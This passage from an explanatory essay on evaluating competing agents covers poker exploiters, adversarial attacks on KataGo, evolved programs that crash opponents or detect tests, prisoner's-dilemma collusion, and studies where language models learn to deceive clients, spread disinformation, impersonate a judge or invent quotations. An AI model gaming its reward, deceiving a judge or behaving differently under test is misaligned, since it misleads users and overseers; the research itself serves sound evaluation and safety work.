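If the players take turns in each role, the exploiter's true average winnings are a lower bound on the agent's exploitability. A loss by the exploiter doesn't show that the agent is hard to exploit, because another exploiter might succeed.

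Lisý and Bowling (2017) show in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* how far such a bound can fall short. Their exploiter uses the agent's strategy to calculate the chance that the agent holds each hand, then picks the action that would win most if neither side bet again. They first tested it on a player that calls every bet, whose true exploitability is about 50 big blinds per hand.

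| What the exploiter may do | Its winnings in big blinds per hand |
|---|---|
| Never bet | 0 |
| Bet in all four rounds | 34 |
| Bet only in the last two rounds | 49 |

The exploiter wins less when it can bet in every round because it bets all its chips as soon as it is the favorite. If it waited for more cards, it could avoid some of the hands it loses.

The restrictions mattered even more against a stronger program, which had learned to distinguish all hands but considered only a few bet sizes. An exploiter limited to the same bet sizes lost 0.5 big blinds per hand to it. With 56 betting options, the exploiter won 2.4 big blinds per hand. Someone who had run only the first test might have concluded that the program was safe.

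Lisý and Bowling also tested two of the top three no-limit programs from the 2016 poker competition. In matches among the top three, the margins had been less than 0.024 big blinds per hand. The exploiter won up to 4.0 big blinds per hand from Slumbot and 3.3 from Act1. Both programs were therefore more exploitable than a player that folds every hand, which loses only 0.75 big blinds per hand.

### The Go program that lost to a bad player

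In Go, two players take turns placing stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones. For *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo, which had learned the game through self-play and was then the strongest publicly available Go program. They did not change KataGo during this training, and they let the opponent query KataGo's neural network to predict its replies. Training the opponent took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

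The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. A visit is one step of the search that KataGo runs before it moves, and at this setting KataGo is probably much stronger than the best human players. KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games when it used ten million visits per move, which take over an hour on good consumer hardware.

The attacker that beats KataGo plays Go badly, and even amateurs beat it. It wins by exploiting one type of position that KataGo misjudges. KataGo's estimate of its chances typically stays over 99% for most of the game and falls only when it is too late to recover.

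The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats the amateurs, and the amateurs beat the attacker, so winning a direct match does not show that a player is better overall. Suppose a pool contains KataGo, the attacker and ten amateurs. If KataGo always beats the amateurs and they always beat the attacker, KataGo has an average win rate of 91% and the attacker has 9%. A developer who replaced KataGo with the attacker because of their direct match would get a far worse player.

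Here the win count ranks the two agents sensibly and the direct match does not. However, the direct match shows that a weak player can beat KataGo almost every time, which a reader could not tell from KataGo's 91%.

The attacker is also the kind of specialist that can block later champions in a dominance tournament. It did well against a version of KataGo from about a quarter of the way through training but not against a much earlier one, so it could join the list of champions only if that earlier version was not on it.

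Wang and colleagues point out that cycles should be rare among highly skilled players if games resemble spinning tops. Their attacker forms a cycle with KataGo but is not highly skilled, so tournaments between strong programs would probably miss this kind of weakness.

### How later defences fared

KataGo's developer responded by starting 0.08% of the training games from positions of the type KataGo misjudged. The original attacker then won none of 50 games against a version from May 2023, even when that version used only 32 visits per move. But Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of 400 games against the same version with 4,096 visits per move. A retest with only the original attacker would have suggested that the developer had fixed the problem.

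In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two other approaches. In one, an attacker and a defender took turns learning to beat each other for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, to find out whether the network design had caused the weakness. They trained new attackers against every defence.

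| Defence | Attacker's win rate | Defender's visits per move |
|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 version | 65% | 4,096 |
| More practice positions, May 2024 version | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds, against the last attacker in the series | 42% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds, against a separately trained attacker | 81% | 512 |
| Vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

All the attackers in this table exploited variants of the original weakness. Another attacker found an entirely different weakness and won 91% of its games against the December 2023 version with 512 visits.

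A master tournament would have made the nine-round experiment look like a success, even though the separately trained attacker won 81% of its games against the final defender. That attacker had never met the intermediate defenders and had used less than 5% as much computation as the final defender. With at least 16 visits per move, defenders usually beat all the attackers from earlier rounds, and attackers usually beat all the earlier defenders, so both sides seemed to make steady historical progress.

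Three of the intermediate defenders also seemed unusually robust because the attackers trained against them did poorly, but the attacker from the ninth round later beat all three. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier attackers had got stuck during training and that these defenders were probably no more robust than the final one.

The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained attacker won only 4% of its games when the final defender used 4,096 visits. The attacker that won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version won only 27% when KataGo used 65,536 visits, according to *Beyond the Board*, an article on the project published by the research institute FAR.AI.

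A worst-case test in a complex game should report how much computation the attack took as well as its win rate. Perfect play in Go is out of reach, so every program must have some weakness, and a player trained for long enough could always beat KataGo by being stronger. It is more worrying when a weak player can beat it with little computation. Tseng and colleagues therefore ask how much computation an attacker needs, whether the defender can protect itself by searching longer, and whether the defender makes losing mistakes that a person would avoid.

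An evaluator can also look for weaknesses without training an exploiter. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes a method for simulated football that varies the starting situation instead. It estimates how much better a reference agent does than the tested agent from the same situation. It then makes small changes to the situations with the largest gaps and keeps those with the largest gaps it finds for each part of the field. The results show where the agent is weak, but they don't show whether an opponent could create these situations in a real match.

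### Two evenly matched card players

*Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks in Legends of Code and Magic* (Rubin, September 2026) compares direct matches with tests against trained exploiters in a card game where players build decks and cannot see each other's hands. ByteRL, the game's 2022 champion, chooses its moves with a neural network and no search. Rubin trained a network to imitate the runner-up and added search. The resulting agent samples possible hands and decks for its opponent, tries out plans for its turn, and picks the plan with the best average result.

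Under the official time limit, this agent won 51.35% of 10,000 games against ByteRL, with a margin of error of about one point, so the two are almost equally strong head to head. Rubin then trained new opponents against frozen copies of ByteRL and two weaker settings of the search agent.

| Frozen agent | Average win rate of the trained opponent at the end | Highest win rate |
|---|---|---|
| ByteRL | 90.1% | 97.0% |
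| Search agent, 16 samples | 61.9% | 65.0% |
| Search agent, 64 samples | 69.3% | 74.5% |

In the exploitation tests, the agent with 16 samples gave up 28 percentage points less than ByteRL. A direct match had not shown such a large difference, as a search agent scored 50.5% against ByteRL. But in that match the search agent used 64 samples and did not know its opponent's deck, while in the exploitation tests it knew which cards the deck contained.

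Rubin trained only one opponent for each frozen agent, so the results don't show how much the outcome varies between runs. The seven-point difference between 16 and 64 samples may be chance, so it doesn't establish that more samples make the agent easier to exploit. The ByteRL figure is more reliable because other researchers had reached 90.4% with the same method in an earlier experiment.

The low figures for the search agent are also only lower bounds. Both training runs had levelled off, but a different learning method might have found a better counter-strategy. The version that played the 10,000 official games used up to 384 samples per decision. Rubin did not train an opponent against that version, so its exploitability is unknown.

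### When the worst case is the wrong goal

A developer who knows that the opponents will be weak and how they play can do better than the least exploitable strategy. Against the player that picks rock half the time, the equal-chances strategy breaks even, while always playing paper wins an average of 0.25 points per game. But an opponent who expects paper can play scissors and win every game.

The developer can also mix the two. Suppose an agent plays paper in a share λ of its games and chooses with equal chances in the rest. It wins 0.25λ per game from the known player, but a best response wins λ from it. If the chance of meeting the known player is c, and all other opponents play the best response, the agent's average result is

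c · 0.25λ − (1 − c) · λ

This is positive only if c is above 80%. In that case, always playing paper gives the best average result; otherwise, the developer should keep equal chances. The threshold differs in other games, but the decision still depends on how likely opponents are to know and exploit the agent's weakness.

Few opponents are likely to find an agent's worst weaknesses if they meet it only once and cannot study it. The risk is greater if anyone can download the agent and train against it, as with KataGo. Keeping the program private does not remove the risk, because an attack can carry over to other programs. A strong Go player who helped research the KataGo attack learned the method by studying the attacking program's games. This player then won more than 90% of games, without a computer's help, against a top-ranked KataGo bot that someone else was running online.

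## Checking how the wins were obtained

The tests described so far show which agents win, against whom and how often, but not how they win. An agent can win because its opponent crashes or because a judge believes a false claim.

### Wins that break the match

In 1997, students in an AI class at the University of Texas at Austin entered programs in a five-in-a-row tournament on an infinitely large board. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes how one entry, an evolved neural network, won many games by opening with a move extremely far away. The opposing programs enlarged their stored copy of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited the match.

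The network could pick such squares because its output units used an exponential function, which turns moderate values into enormous coordinates. If a move is a million squares away along both axes, an opponent that stores every square between the moves needs 10¹² squares, or a terabyte at one byte each. A program that lists only the occupied squares needs one more entry for the same move.

Direct matches would not have revealed the problem, because the network did beat each of these opponents. A check for illegal moves might have missed it too, since distant moves are legal on an infinite board. The simplest remedy is to record how each game ends and count crashes and timeouts separately from completed games. Organisers should also decide in advance whether coping with strange input is part of the contest, because the network's wins were legitimate if it is.

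Evolved programs can also damage the scoring. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in automatic program repair, where a candidate's score depended on how closely its output matched stored target files. One candidate deleted the files, and the scoring program then gave perfect scores to it and all its competitors. Anyone who looked only at the scores would have thought the whole population had suddenly improved.

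Special tests for such behaviour can also fail. Charles Ofria wanted to stop a population of self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed those that were faster than their parents. The programs evolved to detect the test's unchanging inputs and stopped copying themselves there. When Ofria varied the inputs, the programs used their faster methods only some of the time, so some still passed the test. He solved the problem by measuring their speed in the actual population. Evaluators should therefore inspect games from the real competition as well as games arranged for inspection.

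### Collusion in the prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each player gets three points if both cooperate and one point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets five points and the other gets none. Tournaments usually use the iterated version, in which two programs play many rounds and can react to each other's earlier moves. The program with the most points over all its matches wins.

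The organisers of a 2004 tournament allowed researchers to enter several programs. A group from the University of Southampton entered four teams of 28, which made up 112 of the 223 entries. *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament* (Rogers, Dash and colleagues, 2007) explains the group's method. Each Southampton program began every match with a fixed series of moves so that its teammates could recognise it. Ordinary members cooperated with each other and defected against programs they did not recognise. When they recognised their team's leader, they kept cooperating while the leader defected.

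Over 200 rounds, a leader can score almost 1,000 points against a helper this way. A rival scores only about 200 against the same helper, because both soon defect in every round. Each helper therefore puts the leader about 800 points further ahead of a typical rival.

Southampton programs took the first three places under the standard rules. The winner scored 117,057 points, 16% more than the best program from outside Southampton, according to results that Slany and Kienreich reproduce in *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. Slany and Kienreich had entered a smaller team, whose leader came sixth with 96,291 points. They calculated that 100 more helpers would have raised the leader's score to 196,291 and put it in first place.

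A head-to-head test would have exposed the Southampton method. In simulations with random errors in the moves, Rogers and colleagues had their leader play tit for tat against strangers, cooperating first and then copying the opponent's last move. With four helpers and 18 ordinary programs in the pool, the leader averaged 2.57 points per round, while an ordinary tit-for-tat program averaged 2.10. Both played strangers in nearly the same way, so the leader's advantage came from its helpers. The helpers also lowered the ordinary tit-for-tat program's average, which had been 2.25 before the team joined.

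Removing the weakest programs, as in the poker run-off, works only if the helpers have low scores. In these simulations they came second to fifth, ahead of all 18 ordinary programs. Random errors often made the ordinary programs retaliate against each other, but the helpers kept cooperating once they had exchanged passwords. When Rogers and colleagues repeatedly removed the program with the lowest total so far, the five-program team won every tournament, compared with 96% of tournaments without removals.

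Reading the games can raise suspicion of collusion but may not prove it. In a 2005 league that allowed one entry per team, Slany and Kienreich noticed two low-ranked programs that kept cooperating while the winner defected. These programs treated Slany and Kienreich's own entry the same way, although the researchers had arranged nothing with them. Slany and Kienreich concluded that the winner had probably triggered this behaviour by accident while trying to restore cooperation. They also proved that no procedure can decide in every case whether programs are colluding.

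Limiting each team to one entry helps only if organisers can verify who the entrants are. Slany and Kienreich entered programs under an invented name in 2004, apparently without the organisers noticing. A more robust check is to recalculate the ranking without each entrant's other programs. In *Engineering design of strategies for winning iterated prisoner's dilemma competitions*, Li, Hingston and Kendall similarly propose evaluating strategies over many randomly composed groups of participants. A leader that depends on its helpers will do much worse in groups with few of them.

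### Why tit for tat never wins a match

Tit for tat became famous through two tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised around 1980. It had the highest total score in both, although without random errors it cannot outscore its opponent in any single match.

The gap between the players' scores changes only when one defects and the other cooperates. Tit for tat falls five points behind when its opponent first defects, and catches up only if the opponent later cooperates while tit for tat is still answering the last defection. Since each gain follows an equal loss, tit for tat finishes either level or five points behind.

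A program that always defects has the opposite record. It never cooperates, so no opponent can outscore it. Over 200 rounds, it beats tit for tat by 204 points to 199. But two tit-for-tat players score 600 points each when they play each other, while two players that always defect score 200 each.

Suppose a pool contains two tit-for-tat players and n players that always defect, and each pair plays one match. Their totals are

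Tit for tat: 600 + 199n

Always defect: 2 · 204 + 200(n − 1) = 208 + 200n

Tit for tat has the higher total as long as n is below 392, because a single match between two cooperative players outweighs hundreds of narrow losses. A dominance tournament that compared points within each match would add the program that always defects as a champion and then accept no others. Total points are the better criterion here because they include what an agent gains through cooperation.

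This lesson applies only to games in which the players' combined score can vary, such as bargaining and trade. In zero-sum games such as chess or two-player poker, a player can do well in a match only by doing better than its opponent.

Even in the prisoner's dilemma, the more cooperative player does not always score higher. In the Southampton group's pool of 18 ordinary programs, tit for tat ranked fourth without random errors, and the program that always defects ranked 15th. With errors, the defector outscored tit for tat, 2.278 points per round to 2.245. A single mistaken defection can start a long series of retaliations between two tit-for-tat players. An evaluator can see how a program earned its total by also reporting its opponents' points.

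Some strategies win matches by forcing an opponent to accept a smaller share of the gains. Adami and Hintze (2012) found that these extortionate strategies were not stable in an evolving population. Extortionate strategies gain little when they play each other, and less coercive strategies replaced them.

### Agents that stop testing each other

During training, agents can learn to go easy on each other without using a password. In self-play, each agent also teaches the other, and it is useful as a teacher only if it looks for the other's mistakes. If one program writes questions for another and earns a point for every correct answer, it will soon ask the same easy question every time, such as the sum of two and two, and both programs will get perfect scores.

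If one player can win only when the other loses, they cannot both have high scores, but they may be able to draw. Suppose a developer replaces the champion only when a slightly changed copy beats it. If the champion just moves a piece back and forth, and every copy does much the same, every game is a draw and the developer never replaces the champion. In 1998, Sevan Ficici and Jordan Pollack called such outcomes "mediocre stable states" because the population stops improving well below the level it could reach.

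Backgammon seems to be less prone to this problem. In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro's program TD-Gammon learned to play well through self-play, and people credited its learning algorithm. Pollack and Blair, in *Why did TD-Gammon Work?*, reproduced some of its success with a much simpler method. They started with a neural network whose weights were all zero, played it against slightly changed copies, and adjusted the weights whenever a copy won. They concluded that TD-Gammon's success had less to do with its algorithm than people had thought. The game itself probably helped, because backgammon has no draws and the dice often put players in positions they did not choose, so two programs cannot easily repeat a harmless routine.

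Direct matches within the population would not reveal a mediocre stable state. If all the champions draw with each other, the results of a master tournament look the same as those of a tournament between equally strong experts. A match against an outside opponent can distinguish the two cases. The evaluator can also count the draws and the different positions that occur. Many draws alone prove little, since experts draw often in some games, but many draws that pass through only a handful of positions are a good reason to test against outsiders.

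### Winning over a judge

When language models compete to persuade a judge or an audience, a model can win by making a better offer or by misrepresenting its offer. *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by fixing what each competitor could offer. In 50 business scenarios, two models bid for a contract. Each had a private profile with its true abilities, costs and deadlines, and the client saw only what the bidders said. After a session, a model could reflect on the result and rewrite its own instructions.

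In the setting that permitted deception, Alibaba's Qwen model won 12% of its bids before this revision and 56% after it. Its profile had not changed, so the gain came entirely from how it presented itself. An auditor with access to the profiles found that the model also made more false claims after the revision. It had already made at least one false claim in 94% of its sessions before the revision, so the experiment shows how an already dishonest model became better at deceiving.

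A head-to-head test would not have caught this, because the two bidders were already competing directly. The auditor caught it because it could compare each claim with the truth. GPT-4o played both the client and the auditor, so the auditor's main advantage over the client was access to that information, not a stronger model.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) found a similar but smaller effect from training. They trained two small models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated audience members chose between them. The model then learned to imitate the winning message. In a second version, it also learned to predict what the audience thought of both messages.

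El and Zou compared each trained model with its untrained version on 1,024 new items per task. They separately used GPT-4o to check the messages for misrepresentation and disinformation. The table shows results for the second version of the training.

| Model and task | Win rate against untrained model | Deceptive messages before training | Deceptive messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
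| Llama, sales | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The best-known figure from the experiment is a 188.6% increase in disinformation, the rise from 1.7% to 4.8% in Qwen's social media posts. If each percentage comes from 1,024 messages, this is the only increase in the table clearly too large to be chance. The smaller increases are more convincing together than separately, because nearly all the measured changes are increases. The exception is Llama's posts, which became more accurate while winning more often, so training for an audience's approval evidently does not always lead to more deception.

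Even if every additional misleading pitch from Llama had turned a loss into a win, deception would account for only 0.3 percentage points of its 5.9-point gain in sales. Unless GPT-4o missed many exaggerations, the rest must have come from something else, such as a more appealing style.

Replacing the simulated audience with people did not expose the problem either. In a test of the Llama sales pitches, people preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). This confirms that the training made the pitches more persuasive, but the buyers could not know which claims were false. Finding invented claims requires comparing the pitches with the product descriptions. In one of El and Zou's examples, a trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description mentioned no such material.

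Competition can also lower quality without any deception. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), agents adapted to produce and read less text, and their accuracy also fell. Selection across the population caused this decline, not one agent exploiting a flaw in the scoring. An evaluator who tracked only the amount of text would have recorded an improvement.

### Debates in which winning helps the judge

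Debate training uses the same kind of contest to make judgments more accurate. Two models argue about an answer, a weaker model or a person decides who is right, and the winner earns the reward. Supporters expect each side to expose the other's mistakes, so that telling the truth becomes the easier way to win.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tested this on mathematics problems. One model wrote solutions, and a weaker model judged whether the final answers were correct. The researchers knew the right answers but didn't use them in training. When trained without an opponent, the model learned to fool the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy eventually fell, and most of its solutions came to include text that impersonated the judge.

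In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which argued that the solution was wrong. The solver's reward was the share r of the judge's votes that accepted its solution, and the critic's reward was 1 − r. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. The solver's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% with rewards based on the right answers. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the latter two, and accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued.

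This success depended on limiting how much the critic could write. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic won on almost all problems by writing long critiques, which the judge tended to believe. Its win rate alone would have made this critic look excellent. Limiting critiques to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain subtle mistakes.

Kenton and colleagues also played solvers and critics from slightly different stages of training against each other. Both sides improved early on, and the results showed no clear cycles. Such matches can measure progress at winning debates, but not whether a critic wins with valid objections. To check that, the researchers compared the judge's verdicts with the known answers and read the arguments. With a deliberately weakened judge, they found critics that invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the question.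 Letting the solver reply kept the judge's verdicts more accurate.

An earlier paper, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024), tested whether better debaters help a less informed judge. Models debated questions about short stories that they could read, while the judge saw only the passages they quoted. After training, the model won 67% of its debates against an average version from the tournament, up from 31%. The judge was also about four percentage points more accurate when it heard the trained debaters.

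Training a single model to persuade the judge without an opponent did not improve accuracy. With training, debaters came to quote almost twice as much of the story, while the lone persuaders quoted less and repeated themselves more. Debaters' success with the original judge had a correlation of 0.98 with their success with a different judge, compared with 0.51 for the lone persuaders. This suggests that some of what the lone persuaders learned was specific to one judge's weaknesses.

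Surprisingly, most of the benefit of debate seemed to come from hearing arguments for both answers, and little from the debaters' replies to each other. Judges were right 77% of the time after debates, 75% when they read arguments for both answers from models that had not seen each other's arguments, and 68% when they read arguments for only one answer.

These results fit an earlier finding in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Khan and colleagues made debaters more persuasive without further training and found that debate's advantage over one-sided persuasion grew with the debaters' ability. Arnesen and colleagues caution that this trend was unclear for the strongest debaters.

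Participants could check more in the debates than in the bidding contests. The debaters had read the same story, and the judge could rely on their quotations. In the bidding contests, neither the client nor the rival could see a bidder's true abilities, so the rival often could not expose a lie even when it had every reason to. This probably explains much of the difference in results, although none of these experiments varied that factor alone.

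The judge also has to make good use of what an opponent reveals. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that a critic is useful only if it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks its objections instead of repeating them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found that debates raised people's accuracy on unfamiliar scientific topics from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance.

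Persuasive tricks can also sway human judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to judge debates about detective stories with known culprits. They rewrote one side's arguments to include logical fallacies, unnecessary jargon, extra length or an early claim meant to anchor the judge's opinion. These changes moved verdicts toward that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, with a margin of error of almost six points. A typical trick may have a smaller effect, because they kept only rewrites that had already swayed at least one AI judge.

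In half of the rewritten debates, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues gave the tricks to the side accusing the real culprit, and in the rest they gave them to the other side. Evaluators can use the same design to test a judge before training debaters to win its approval. If the verdict changes with the style while the evidence stays the same, training will probably reward the style too.
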